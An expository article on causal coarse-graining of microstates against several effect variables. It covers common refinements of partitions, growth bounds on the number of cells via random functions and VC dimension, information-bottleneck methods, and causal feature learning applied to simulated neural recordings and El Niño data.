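# Coarsening microstates against many effect variables at once

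## Coarsening for one effect and for several

Coarse-graining means describing a system with fewer distinctions than it has. For example, a physicist may give the temperature of a gas without the position of each molecule, and a climate scientist may report El Niño without the underlying grid of sea temperatures. One principled way to choose which distinctions to drop is to pick something the system affects and ignore every difference that doesn't change that effect. For a single effect, this can shrink the description enormously. But most people who study a system care about several effects, and a detail that is irrelevant to one may matter to another. A description that works for all of them has to keep every detail that matters to any of them, which may be nearly all of the details.

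### The merging rule

A microstate is one complete low-level state of a system, such as an image with every pixel's value specified. A partition divides the microstates into groups, called cells, so that each microstate belongs to exactly one cell. Any question with one definite answer per microstate gives a partition in which microstates with the same answer share a cell.

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, gave a causal version of this for images and a behaviour that the images influence. Write T for the behaviour, which is the effect variable here, and man(I = i) for the act of setting the image to i while touching nothing else in the world. Two images i and j belong in the same cell exactly when

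P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)).

The effect can be probabilistic. If two images each make a viewer press a button with probability 0.7, they belong to the same cell, however different they look. The cells then serve as the values of a new variable, called a macro-variable. Its value captures everything about the image that helps predict what setting the image will do to T. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, describe the same relation as equivalence "with respect to" an effect, since a partition of this kind is always defined relative to some effect.

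A barometer reading predicts the weather because air pressure drives both, but moving the needle doesn't change the weather. Readings should therefore all be merged when grouped by their effect on the weather, although a rule based on prediction alone would keep some of them apart. The grouping also depends on which effect is chosen. Chalupka and colleagues point out that a reading may well cause someone to pack an umbrella, and for that effect the readings no longer all merge.

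### Several effects at once

Two effects give two partitions of the same microstates, usually with different boundaries. Their common refinement keeps the distinctions made in both. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, defines it by putting two microstates in the same cell only if they share a cell in every given partition. Svozil (2026), in *The Logic of Partitions and Partition Logics*, constructs it by intersecting each cell of one partition with each cell of the other and keeping the nonempty intersections. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, describe it as the coarsest partition that refines both, where one partition refines another if each of its cells lies inside a cell of the other. "Coarsest" is needed because the partition into single microstates also refines both, and it may keep distinctions that neither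 effect requires.

The literature has no settled name for this operation. Svozil calls it the join and notes that "join" and "meet" are swapped under the opposite ordering convention. Madaleno, Misra and Markham (2026) call it the meet in *Coarsening Causal DAG Models*, where they group the variables of a causal graph rather than its microstates. "Common refinement" is unambiguous under either convention.

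A partition separates a pair of microstates if it puts them in different cells. Svozil gives an identity by which the common refinement of two partitions separates exactly the pairs that at least one of the two separates. Adding an effect can therefore add separated pairs but never remove any, so it never makes the common refinement coarser. The common refinement puts every microstate in a cell of its own exactly when each pair is separated by at least one effect.

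When effects involve chance, the common refinement of their partitions can merge microstates that give the effects different joint distributions. Suppose one microstate makes two lamps come on independently, each with probability one half, and another makes both come on with probability one half and otherwise neither. Each lamp has the same distribution under both microstates, so both partitions merge the two microstates, and so does the common refinement. But exactly one lamp comes on half the time under the first microstate and never under the second. Someone who cares how the effects occur together has to count the pair as an effect in its own right.

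### Eight states of three bits

In this example, a microstate is a string of three bits a, b and c, so there are eight microstates, from 000 to 111. Every effect is a fixed function of the bits, so "the same distribution" means "the same value".

Start with two effects. One equals a. The other equals b xor c, which is 1 when b and c differ and 0 when they agree. Each splits the eight strings into two cells of four, and their common refinement has four cells:

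{000, 011}, {001, 010}, {100, 111}, {101, 110}.

The two strings in each cell differ in both b and c, because flipping those two bits together changes neither effect.

Adding b as a third effect splits every cell, because the two strings in each cell have different values of b. Each of the eight microstates is then in its own cell. Adding a xor b as a fourth effect changes nothing, because a and b already determine its value. Eight microstates can't form more than eight cells anyway, but a xor b would split no cells even if each microstate had a hundred more bits.

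The effect a xor b is redundant only relative to the effects already included. If it had come third, before b, it would have split the four cells into eight, and b would then have added nothing. Garrabrant uses the same trio in a worked example whose proof relies on the fact that any two of the three determine the remaining one. Checking the effects in pairs does not reveal the redundancy. Ellerman (2021), in *Introduction to Logical Entropy and Its Relationship to Shannon Entropy*, gives a version with two dice that records only whether each die is odd or even and whether the sum is odd or even. Any two of these three facts are statistically independent, but the third still adds no distinction to the other two.

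The number of cells also depends on which microstates can occur. When all eight strings can occur, the effects a, b and c give eight cells. Svozil applies the same three effects to the four strings with an even number of ones (000, 011, 101 and 110), where they give only four cells because any two bits fix the third.

### Four measures of size

The simplest measure of a partition is its number of cells, which gives a cell that almost never occurs the same weight as one that occurs often.

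Entropy corrects for that. A cell with probability p contributes p × log₂(1/p), and the sum over all cells is the entropy in bits. Eight equally likely cells have an entropy of 3 bits. If one of the eight has probability 0.93 and the other seven have 0.01 each, the entropy falls to about 0.56 bits, although the number of cells is the same. Ellerman interprets entropy as the average minimum number of yes-or-no partitions that must be combined to make the same distinctions, which relates it to cells and pairs. But entropy requires a probability for each microstate, and the merging rule does not supply any. Chalupka and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming a distribution over interventions, so calculating the entropy of a causal partition requires a further assumption about how often each microstate occurs.

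Each effect can be written as a list of numbers, one per microstate. The linear dimension of the effects is the smallest number of these lists from which all the others can be computed as weighted sums, plus a constant if necessary. A representation, meaning the internal activity from which a trained network computes its outputs, also has a linear dimension. It is the number of independent directions needed to describe that activity.

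In the three-bit example, with all strings equally likely, the measures run as follows.

| Effects so far | Pairs separated (of 28) | Cells | Entropy in bits | Linear dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| a, b xor c | 24 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| a, b xor c, b | 28 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| a, b xor c, b, a xor b | 28 | 8 | 3 | 4 |

The fourth effect, a xor b, in the last row changes no cell but adds a dimension, because no weighted sum of the other three lists produces it. Together, the seven effects formed by xors of a, b and c (including the three bits themselves) have linear dimension seven on the same eight cells. The linear dimension can also be small when there are many cells. The single effect 4a + 2b + c takes a different whole number from 0 to 7 on each string, so it isolates all eight microstates with a linear dimension of one.

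The remaining measure, the number of separate variables, causes the most trouble, even though it looks the most natural. Any partition can be written as one variable by numbering its cells and using the cell number as the variable's value. In an example from Chalupka and colleagues, one four-valued cause can equally well be written as two yes-or-no causes, the presence of a horizontal bar in an image and the presence of a vertical one, and the cells give no reason to prefer either version.

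The same eight cells can be described by one variable, two, or three. Garrabrant calls a set of variables a factorization if every combination of their values picks out exactly one state. A set of eight states has 1,681 factorizations. One is the single eight-valued variable, 840 pair a yes-or-no variable with a four-valued one, and 840 consist of three yes-or-no variables. If one of the eight states is removed, the only factorization left is the single seven-valued variable, because seven is prime.

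Even when the number of bits is fixed at three, the partition does not determine which three. The bits a, b and c give the same partition as a, b xor c and b. Garrabrant connects this with an old puzzle of the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A symbol that is 0 or 1 and blue or green can be described by its number and colour, or by contrived predicates such as "blue and 0, or green and 1". Most people feel that colour and number are the better concepts. The cells alone cannot give that feeling formal content, but Garrabrant suggests, in a part of the paper marked as speculative, that patterns of statistical independence can give it some.

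The number of variables is meaningful only if there are limits on how the variables may be encoded and how the effects may be read out of them. If every variable has to be yes-or-no, eight cells need at least three variables. Limits on the readout, the function that computes one effect from the variables, restrict which effects can be recovered. A single cutoff recovers a from the packed number 4a + 2b + c, since a is 1 exactly when the number is 4 or more. To recover b xor c, the readout has to change its answer four times between 0 and 7, so a single cutoff is not enough even though the packed number determines b xor c. A readout restricted to weighted sums can't compute b xor c even when a, b and c are kept as three separate numbers. Much of the disagreement over whether a description is "compact" depends on limits like these, which people often leave unstated.

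### Compact set or proliferation

An open question is how these measures change as more effects are added. The effects may all depend on the same few underlying quantities, in which case a small set of shared variables soon suffices and each further effect adds almost no new distinctions. Or each effect may require a distinction of its own, so that the common refinement gradually approaches the full list of microstates. The three-bit example cannot show which happens, because it reaches its limit after three effects. Realistic systems are too large to reach that limit in practice. For example, an image of 100 by 100 pixels with 32 bits per pixel has 2^320,000 possible microstates.

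The definitions don't settle whether a given system has useful macro-variables, which Chalupka and colleagues treat as an empirical matter. They concede that causal macro-variables may be "barely coarser (if at all)" than the microscopic variables beneath them. They hope for a manageable number of cells, and compare this hope to the assumptions people make whenever they cluster data. Their concession already applies to a single pair of high-dimensional systems, and by the pair-counting argument, adding effects can never reduce the number of cells.

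Researchers can test the question in machine learning. In multi-task learning, they train one model on several targets, usually with shared internal layers and a separate output for each target. Here an input is a microstate, each task's output is an effect variable, and the activity of the shared layers is the representation from which a usually simple readout computes each output. Because an experimenter can feed the network any input, no hidden common cause confounds input and output the way air pressure confounds barometer readings and weather.

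A network that gets every task right must give different internal activity to any two inputs that some task separates, because otherwise the readout would return the same answer for both. So its representation is at least as fine as the common refinement of the tasks. If the readouts are weighted sums, the representation also needs at least as many dimensions as the linear dimension of the targets, though classifiers usually apply a threshold after the weighted sum, which loosens this second bound. Training may also leave in distinctions that no task needs. A compact representation is therefore good evidence that the tasks share a small set of variables, but a large one is much weaker evidence that they don't.

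## Forty yes-or-no effects: how fast the cells multiply

With N = 2^20 microstates, a little over a million, and m yes-or-no effects, each microstate has a pattern of m answers. Two microstates share a cell of the common refinement exactly when their patterns match. There are 2^m possible patterns and N microstates, so the number of cells is at most the smaller of 2^m and N. How close it comes to that limit depends on how the effects are related.

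### Unrelated effects

Suppose a fair coin decides every answer separately, once for each microstate and each effect, and the answers stay fixed from then on. A single microstate misses a given pattern with probability 1 − 2^−m. The tosses are independent, so all N microstates miss it with probability (1 − 2^−m)^N. Summing the chance of being occupied over all 2^m patterns gives the expected number of cells:

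2^m × (1 − (1 − 2^−m)^N).

At m = 10 there are about a thousand microstates for every pattern, so in practice every pattern contains at least one microstate, which gives 1,024 cells. At m = 20 there are exactly as many patterns as microstates, and about 37% of the patterns are empty, which leaves roughly 663,000 cells.

Beyond that point it is easier to count the pairs of microstates that no effect has separated yet. A million microstates form about 550 billion pairs, or N²/2. A random effect gives two microstates the same answer half the time, so each new effect halves the expected number of unseparated pairs. On average, thirty effects leave about 512 pairs and forty leave about half a pair. The factor of two in "2 log₂ N effects separate everything" comes from the square in N²/2, the number of pairs to be separated.

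In 1961, Rényi's *On random generating elements of a finite Boolean algebra* approached this problem from information theory. He imagined someone trying to identify an unknown element by learning which of several sets contain it. If the sets are well chosen, log₂ N of them are enough (20 in this case), for example one for each binary digit of the element's number. Random sets need only about twice as many, which Rényi called "rather surprising" because he thought one would expect far more. He also worked out how sharp the threshold is. With 2 log₂ N + c random effects, the probability that they separate all the microstates approaches exp(−1/2^(c+1)) as N grows. For a million microstates, that is about 61% at forty effects, 98% at forty-five, and one in nine million at thirty-five.

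All this assumes effects that split the microstates roughly evenly. If each effect has a 1% chance of being yes for each microstate, two microstates have the same value 98% of the time, and it takes almost 1,400 effects to bring the expected number of unseparated pairs down to a half. Rényi (1965), in *On the Theory of Random Search*, gives the extreme case, where each effect is yes for only one microstate. Separating N microstates then requires N − 1 effects. He also proves that, when all microstates are equally likely, the entropies of the effects in any separating set must add up to at least log₂ N. An evenly split yes-or-no effect contributes one bit towards the 20 bits needed here, while an effect that picks out one microstate in a million contributes about 0.00002 bits.

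### Effects that share two coordinates

Now give every microstate two coordinates, like a point on a map, and let each effect be a straight line across the map, with yes on one side and no on the other. The points on one side of a line form a half-plane. (Some of the networks discussed later learn tasks of this kind.)

The first line makes two cells. Each later line crosses every earlier line at most once. The mth line therefore meets at most m − 1 crossing points, which cut it into at most m pieces, and each piece splits one existing cell in two. So the mth line adds at most m cells, and m lines make at most

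1 + m + m(m − 1)/2

cells. They reach this maximum when no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point, provided there are microstates in all the regions.

The same argument works with more coordinates. In D dimensions the boundary of an effect is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space. The earlier hyperplanes cut the new one into regions, just as the earlier lines cut the new line into pieces, and each region splits one existing cell. Starting from one cell and adding one for each split gives at most C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,D) cells, where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m effects.

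| Effects | Random functions (expected cells) | Half-planes, D = 2 (at most) | Half-spaces, D = 5 (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 56 | 638 |
| 20 | about 663,000 | 211 | 21,700 |
| 40 | about 1,048,576 | 821 | 760,099 |

In the half-plane column, the number of cells keeps growing until the microstates run out. A thousand lines can make 500,501 cells, and 1,448 lines can make enough to isolate each of the million microstates. Yet two coordinates are enough to compute every effect, however many lines are added. Counting cells is therefore the wrong way to judge compactness here, because the count can be large and growing even when a few shared variables determine every effect.

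The growth rate is more informative than the count. Forty half-spaces in five dimensions can have more cells than twenty random functions, so a single count isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. Going from twenty effects to forty multiplies the count by about 4 for half-planes and about 35 for half-spaces in five dimensions, close to 2^2 and 2^5. For random functions, each added effect doubles the count until microstates begin to run short.

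The formula also gives a lower limit on the number of shared variables. Twenty half-spaces in ten dimensions make at most 616,666 cells, fewer than the 663,000 expected from twenty random effects. Recovering all twenty effects with simple cutoffs therefore takes at least 11 shared variables. At forty effects, the same reasoning gives a minimum of only six, because the number of microstates caps the random count while the geometric limit keeps rising.

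This lower limit assumes that each readout is a cutoff on a weighted sum. Without that restriction, the microstate's number would always be enough as the only variable, but the readouts would be complicated. A random effect switches between yes and no about half a million times along the numbered line. If every effect switched at most s times, m effects would have at most ms switching points in total, and so at most ms + 1 cells.

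### The dual shatter function

Half-planes are one case of a general pattern that Toruńczyk (2023) covers in his lecture notes, *Selected topics in combinatorics revolving around Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension*. His basic object is a set system, which is a domain together with a family of its subsets. Here the domain is the set of microstates, and each yes-or-no effect corresponds to the subset of microstates where the answer is yes. The family contains the subset for every effect that might come up, for instance all half-planes.

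The dual shatter function of the family, π*(m), is the largest number of occupied cells in the Venn diagram of m or fewer of its sets. That is the largest number of cells the common refinement of m effects can have. Some groups of effects are fully crossed, in the sense that every one of their possible answer patterns occurs. The size of the largest fully crossed group is the dual VC-dimension, after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Call it d. The Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, applied to the answer patterns, then gives

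π*(m) ≤ C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d).

For fixed d, the right-hand side grows no faster than a constant times m^d.

For half-planes, d is 2, because two lines can make all four patterns but three lines make at most seven of the eight. The lemma therefore gives 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 again.

The proof uses the same step as the geometry. When one effect is removed and then added back, the number of cells grows by the number of cells that effect splits. If the split cells contained every pattern of some d other effects, adding the removed effect back would give every pattern of d + 1 effects, which contradicts the choice of d. So the split cells obey the limit for d − 1, just as the pieces of a new line obey the limit for one dimension fewer, and the full limit follows by induction.

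It follows that, with an unlimited supply of microstates, either a family of effects contains fully crossed groups of every size, and π*(m) = 2^m for all m, or the number of cells grows at most like a power of m. But π*(m) is the number of cells for the worst choice of m effects from the family, and a particular choice may produce far fewer, as when forty parallel lines make only 41 cells.

The better-known VC-dimension swaps the roles of effects and microstates. It is the size of the largest set of microstates to which the family's effects can give every possible assignment of yes and no. In learning theory, it governs how many examples a learner needs to pick out the right member of the family. Toruńczyk leaves it as an exercise to prove that if the VC-dimension is at most d, the dual VC-dimension is below 2^(d+1). Half-planes have a VC-dimension of 3, so their dual dimension must be below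 16, and it is actually 2. The bound is loose, but it shows that if one dimension is finite, so is the other.

Discs, rectangles and any other family defined by one fixed formula of polynomial inequalities with adjustable coefficients also have finite VC-dimension, so the boundaries don't have to be straight. The microstates don't need coordinates either. If they are the points of a network that can be drawn on paper without crossing links, and each effect is whether a point has a link to some chosen point, then the number of cells grows only in proportion to m.

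The exponent is not always a count of variables, though. Toruńczyk cites a 1983 theorem of Assouad that any real number from 1 upwards can be the growth exponent of some set system, and constructs one with exponent 3/2. Slow growth is a reason to look for a few shared variables, but it doesn't guarantee that they exist.

### Effects that involve chance

When effects are probabilistic, exact coarsening can fail with just one effect. For example, if the microstates are numbered from 0 to N − 1 and microstate i turns a lamp on with probability i/N, then no two microstates give the lamp the same distribution. The merging rule therefore merges nothing, and this one effect produces the finest possible partition. A disease risk that rises slightly with every cigarette has the same structure.

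Neighbouring microstates in this example differ by less than one part in a million, and very few purposes could depend on a difference that small. Near the middle of the range, an experimenter would need about 550 billion trials on each of two neighbouring microstates just to bring the sampling error down to the size of the difference.

Treating microstates as equivalent when their probabilities differ by at most a tolerance ε does not generally produce a partition, because near-equality is not transitive, as sharing a cell must be. With ε = 0.05, a microstate with probability 0.50 is nearly equal to one with 0.54, and that one is nearly equal to one with 0.58, but 0.50 and 0.58 differ by 0.08. Merging every nearly equal pair would chain all the lamp microstates into a single cell, including those that almost never light the lamp and those that almost always do.

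Allowing a tolerance ε makes coarsening possible again, for example by cutting the range from 0 to 1 into fixed bins of width ε. No cell then contains a difference larger than ε, but two microstates on either side of a bin edge go into different cells even if they are almost identical. The coarsest acceptable partition is also no longer unique, as it was under the exact rule. The microstates at 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58 need two cells, and the middle one can go with either neighbour.

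With m effects, each microstate has m probabilities, and bins of width ε divide the possible combinations into (1/ε)^m boxes. If the effects are unrelated, the microstates scatter over all the boxes. At ε = 0.1, six effects give a million boxes, and if the probabilities are independent and spread evenly, a million microstates occupy about 650,000 of them. With twelve such effects, the expected number of pairs of microstates still sharing a box is about 0.5, roughly the same as with forty fair yes-or-no effects. Graded effects separate the microstates faster because each one can sort them into ten bins instead of two.

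Now suppose the probabilities all vary smoothly with the same D variables, each running from 0 to 1. Specifically, within a small box of side s in these variables, no effect's probability varies by more than L × s, for some fixed L. Boxes of side ε/L then keep every effect within the tolerance ε, and about (L/ε)^D of them fill the space, regardless of the number of effects. With two variables, ε = 0.1 and L = 1, a hundred cells are enough for ten effects or ten thousand.

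The fixed limit applies only if a single partition has to satisfy the tolerance for all the effects together. Binning each effect separately and then taking the common refinement adds new bin edges with every effect, and those edges keep dividing the space as the half-plane boundaries did.

The limit doesn't apply to the half-planes because their probabilities jump from 0 to 1 at the line, so no finite L works for them. If each jump becomes a gradual rise with L = 10, then at ε = 0.1 at most 10,000 cells are needed, however many lines there are. If later effects have steeper and steeper boundaries, L has to rise with them and the number of cells grows again.

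### The information bottleneck

Instead of a fixed tolerance, one can put a price on detail. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed this in 2000 under the name information bottleneck. Write X for the microstate, Y for the effect and C for the compressed description. The method looks for the C that minimises

I(X;C) − β I(C;Y).

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. I(X;C) measures how much detail the description keeps, and when C is an ordinary partition, I(X;C) equals the partition's entropy. I(C;Y) measures how much the description reveals about the effect, and β sets how many bits of detail one bit about the effect is worth. C can't contain more information about Y than about X, so when β ≤ 1, no description scores better than putting every microstate in one cell. Raising β makes finer descriptions worthwhile.

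The bottleneck is soft because it can assign a microstate to several values of C with different probabilities, so the microstate at 0.54 can go partly with 0.50 and partly with 0.58. It also works with averages rather than limiting the worst case as a tolerance does, so it may merge a rare microstate with others whose effects are very different.

Mutual information measures prediction, so the barometer problem returns. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) therefore replaces I(C;Y) with the reduction in uncertainty about Y when someone sets C. Setting C to a value means drawing one of the microstates compatible with that value and bringing it about. This requires a distribution over interventions, which the original merging rule did not need. The paper uses a uniform distribution.

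The causal version provably contains the exact rule as a limiting case. If all the weight is on the effect and none on compression, and C can take exactly as many values as the exact causal partition has cells, then the best descriptions are exactly that partition, up to relabelling. The condition on the number of values is important because nothing penalises extra distinctions when compression is switched off, so someone has to supply the right number of cells in advance.

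The most complex test by Simoes and colleagues simulates a mouse gene with four sites that may each carry a mutation, which makes 16 microstates, and the effect is body mass. Mutations at the first two sites change body mass slightly on their own and much more together, a mutation at the third site partly cancels the joint change, and the fourth site does nothing. The exact partition has four cells. The strain of the mouse influences both body mass and the mutations at the last two sites, so some mutations predict body mass without changing it. With full weight on the effect and four values allowed, the causal method found the right partition in 95% of runs, while the ordinary bottleneck did not find it. The system is still tiny, and they leave larger ones to future work.

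*Encoding Causal Macrovariables*, a 2021 paper by Benedikt Höltgen, applies a bottleneck to much larger data. In a real climate dataset, its algorithm found two variables that match the two known variations of El Niño. But Simoes and colleagues object that the method relies on the ordinary bottleneck and so is limited to systems without confounding.

For several targets, each effect gets its own term and its own price:

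I(X;C) − β₁ I(C;Y₁) − β₂ I(C;Y₂) − … − β_m I(C;Y_m).

A causal version replaces each I(C;Y) term as before. Each term covers only one effect, so the formula leaves out how effects occur together, as the common refinement did with the two lamps.

With several targets, the formula favors detail that many effects share. Suppose all the microstates are equally likely and every target has weight one half, so that a bit of information about a target offsets half a bit of detail. If the targets are the 20 binary digits of the microstate's number, they are independent, so each bit of information about them requires at least one bit of detail but offsets only half a bit. The best description is then a single cell. If the targets are instead forty half-planes that each split the microstates evenly, their common refinement has at most 821 cells, so keeping all of it takes at most 9.7 bits of detail.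 It determines all forty one-bit targets, which together offset 20 bits, so the detail is worth keeping even though no single target would justify keeping its own bit.

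## Images and neural responses: effects with separate causes

A recording of a hundred neurons contains the answers to a vast number of yes-or-no questions, such as whether neuron 7 fired in the first ten milliseconds or whether half the neurons fired together. Each question defines an effect of the image the subject saw, and nobody has to list these effects in advance. If a coarser description of the image preserves the distribution of the whole recording, it also preserves the distribution of every answer and every combination of answers.

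Chalupka and colleagues use a whole recording as the effect in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*. Under the merging rule, two images share a cell exactly when they give every possible recording the same probability. The paper belongs to causal feature learning, in which researchers try to construct macro-variables from raw measurements instead of taking them from experts.

The result is the fundamental causal partition of the images. It is the common refinement of many partitions, one for each recording, where the effect is whether that exact recording occurs. The recordings also have a fundamental causal partition, which groups two recordings together if they are equally likely after every image. Chalupka and colleagues prove that no coarser pair of partitions recovers the probability of every recording after every image.

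### Learning the cells from data

The algorithm starts from experimental data that pair each image the experimenter chose with the recording that followed. It first estimates how likely each recording is after each image. An image may appear only once, so the estimate must also use recordings from similar images, which works only if similar images have similar probabilities. Chalupka and colleagues compress the data with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from a short internal code, and then smooth over the compressed points.

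Next, the algorithm lists the estimated probabilities of all the recordings in the data for each image, and it clusters images with similar lists. It clusters the recordings in the same way, by their probabilities after each image. From 10,000 observed pairs, it must estimate 100 million probabilities. Because the clustering uses these probabilities and not the pixels, two images that look nothing alike can end up in the same cluster.

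The number of true cells is unknown at this stage, so the clustering should produce too many clusters rather than too few. The algorithm then counts how often each cluster of recordings follows each cluster of images and merges clusters with similar counts. Each count pools many observations, so errors in the first estimates partly average out. Finally, a classifier learns from the labelled images to assign new images to cells.

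The merging step now relies on similarity instead of exact equality, so someone has to decide how similar two clusters must be to merge. Chalupka and colleagues set a threshold, but add that merging by hand works best in practice because so few clusters remain by then. In *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*, Chalupka (2017) tried the merging step on an invented study with a known answer, in which red surroundings raise the electrical conductance of people's skin. He deliberately asked for too many clusters, six of hues instead of the true four and six of skin responses instead of the true two. Merging reduced the hues to four clusters but left three clusters of responses, including a small one at the boundary between the true two.

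The same study shows how the method deals with hidden common causes. Warm climates raise skin conductance and also make warm-coloured surroundings more common, so hue predicts skin conductance beyond its causal effect. Grouping the hues by what they predict gives four cells. Chalupka simulated an experiment that set the hue to one value from each cell, 25 times each, and skin conductance was above average 22, 1, 6 and 23 times. He merged the first cell with the last and the second with the third, which left two cells, red and not red. The true probability was 0.1 in both middle cells, but someone who didn't know that might hesitate to merge cells with results of 1 out of 25 and 6 out of 25.

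One experiment per cell is enough because of Chalupka and colleagues' causal coarsening theorem. Two microstates that give the same prediction almost always have the same effect, since otherwise the hidden common cause would have to cancel the causal difference exactly. The causal partition is therefore almost always a coarsening of the predictive one, and the experimenter only has to find out which cells to merge.

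### Two bars and two responses

Chalupka and colleagues test the full algorithm on a simulated experiment with 100 neurons. Each image contains a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither, over random pixel noise. A horizontal bar makes half of the neurons fire in a single joint pulse with probability 0.8. A vertical bar makes the same half fire in a 30 Hz rhythm, also with probability 0.8. The two processes run independently, which gives these probabilities:

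| Bars in the image | No response | Pulse only | Rhythm only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Horizontal | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The image does not affect the other half of the neurons, which fall into their own rhythm half the time. Ordinary clustering of the recordings would split every response in two, depending on whether this rhythm was present. The algorithm received 10,000 images, 2,500 of each kind, and recordings with the neurons in shuffled order. It recovered the four image cells, the four response cells and a table close to the true one. Chalupka and colleagues concede that this is an ideal dataset, which they could design only because they knew the answer.

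Here the huge family of effects is compact by every measure. An image influences the recording only through the probabilities of the four responses, so the probability of any other fact about the recording is a weighted sum of those four numbers. Because the four probabilities add up to one, the family has a linear dimension of three, however many effects it includes.

The response probabilities give a reason to prefer two yes-or-no causes to one four-valued cause, which the four cells alone do not. Suppose one records only whether a pulse occurred. Its probability is 0.8 for images with a horizontal bar and 0 for images without one, whether or not there is a vertical bar, so the four image cells merge into two. Chalupka and colleagues call the pulse a subsidiary effect and the horizontal bar its subsidiary cause. In general, a subsidiary cause is a coarsening of the fundamental cause that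 merges cells exactly when they give the subsidiary effect the same distribution.

The vertical bar is not a subsidiary cause of the pulse, because images with a vertical bar produce a pulse with probability 0 or 0.8, depending on whether they also contain a horizontal bar. Setting "vertical bar present" is therefore an intervention with an ambiguous effect on the pulse. Chalupka compares it to lowering total cholesterol, which can help or harm the heart depending on which kind of cholesterol goes down.

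To find all the subsidiary pairs, a second algorithm goes through every way of grouping the response cells and merges the image cells to match. Leaving out the two extremes (all together and all apart), four response cells allow 13 groupings, and ten of them lead to a coarser cause. Some of the resulting pairs are odd. If the effect is whether there was any response at all, images with only a horizontal bar merge with images with only a vertical one, since both have a 0.8 chance of a response, and the cause becomes the number of kinds of bar in the image. This pair and two others exist only because the two probabilities happen to be equal, and would disappear if the vertical bar produced a response with probability 0.7. The search also grows quickly, because eight response cells allow 4,140 groupings and sixteen allow more than ten billion.

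A further test picks out the two bars. Take two subsidiary causes and combine them by common refinement, which Chalupka and colleagues call the product of the partitions, and do the same with their effects. The two pairs are non-interacting if, for all values,

P(e₁, e₂ | do(c₁, c₂)) = P(e₁ | do(c₁)) × P(e₂ | do(c₂)).

Here do(c) means bringing about any microstate in cell c. For images with both bars, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 as the probability of both responses, which matches the table, and it matches the other entries too. The horizontal bar and the pulse can also be paired with a different subsidiary cause, the presence of both bars, whose effect is that both responses occur. The formula then gives 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.512, but the true probability is 0.64, so these two pairs interact.

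The test leaves only one way to write the four cells as two yes-or-no variables. The alternatives would replace one of the bar variables with "exactly one kind of bar is present", which isn't a subsidiary cause of anything, since an image without bars never produces a response and an image with both bars usually does.

Each additional bar with its own response would add one variable and double the number of cells. Ten such pairs of bars and responses would make 1,024 cells, and at 2,500 images per cell the experiment would need 2.56 million images. Ten yes-or-no variables would still describe every cell, which is far shorter than listing the cells. The description would need one variable per response, because the responses have nothing in common that would allow fewer.

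### Effects that occur together

Because the two bar-and-response pairs don't interact, one could coarsen the images separately against the pulse and the rhythm, then take the common refinement to get the fundamental partition. This method can fail when effects are correlated, as with the two lamps in the first section. The common refinement can then differ from the fundamental partition by as much as the number of microstates allows.

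Suppose each image leads to two coin tosses. Both coins are fair whatever the image, but the image sets the probability that both land heads, which can be anywhere from 0, if the coins never match, to 1/2, if they always do. If a million images each set a different probability, preserving the joint distribution takes a million cells, while preserving only each coin's own distribution takes one.

Adding "the coins match" as a third effect fixes this case, because for two fair coins the probability of a match determines the whole joint distribution. With three coins, even checking every pair may not be enough. If the third coin lands heads exactly when the first two match, the three coins are not jointly independent even though every pair is independent. The joint distribution of m yes-or-no effects has 2^m − 1 free numbers, and the separate probabilities fix only m of them. For ten effects,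 they fix 10 of 1,023.

Causal feature learning treats the whole recording as the effect, so it always preserves the joint distribution of the neurons' responses. Neuroscientists need this distribution to study how neurons synchronise, but not if they only want each neuron's average firing rate. Preserving it can produce many partition cells even when each neuron depends on the image in a simple way.

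### How rare factoring is

Chalupka and colleagues warn that almost all possible systems have no subsidiary causes. A subsidiary cause depends on exact ties, such as the two zeros and the two 0.8s for the pulse, and a randomly filled table would have such ties with probability zero. The same reasoning applies to the cells, since two images share a cell only if they tie on every recording. This supports their concession that macro-variables may be barely coarser than the microstates.

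They reply that ties are informative because chance so rarely produces them. They take coarse, non-interacting subsidiary causes as a strong indicator of independent physical mechanisms. This inference is good for exact ties, because mechanisms that run separately produce them automatically and chance almost never does.

Measured probabilities, however, can only be tied within a tolerance. Two unrelated probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 differ by less than 0.1 about 19% of the time, so a search through thousands of groupings will find some ties by chance. Failing to find ties is not good evidence against separate mechanisms either. If a vertical bar slightly suppressed the pulse, lowering its probability from 0.8 to 0.75, the two mechanisms would still be recognisable, but the horizontal bar would strictly no longer be a subsidiary cause of the pulse. In the simulation, the bars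 factor because Chalupka and colleagues programmed them to. The result shows that the method can find separate mechanisms, but not how often brains or climates have mechanisms separate enough for it to find.

### El Niño in four cells

The first real data came from the Pacific. El Niño is a recurring warming of the eastern equatorial Pacific, and La Niña is the corresponding cooling. In *Unsupervised Discovery of El Nino Using Causal Feature Learning* (2016), Chalupka, Bischoff, Perona and Eberhardt took maps of east–west wind as the cause and maps of sea temperature as the effect. They had 13,140 maps of each kind from 1979 to 2014, on a 9-by-55 grid, so the effect consists of 495 temperatures. Each map is a running weekly average, so maps from successive days share most of their data and there are far fewer than 13,140 independent observations.

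The algorithm returned four wind cells and four temperature cells. In one temperature cell, about three quarters of the maps show at least the half-degree warming that defines El Niño. In another, about 85% show the matching cooling of La Niña. The El Niño cell occurred only when the winds near the equator were unusually westerly, and in about a quarter of those cases. The algorithm found El Niños without any information about when past ones had happened.

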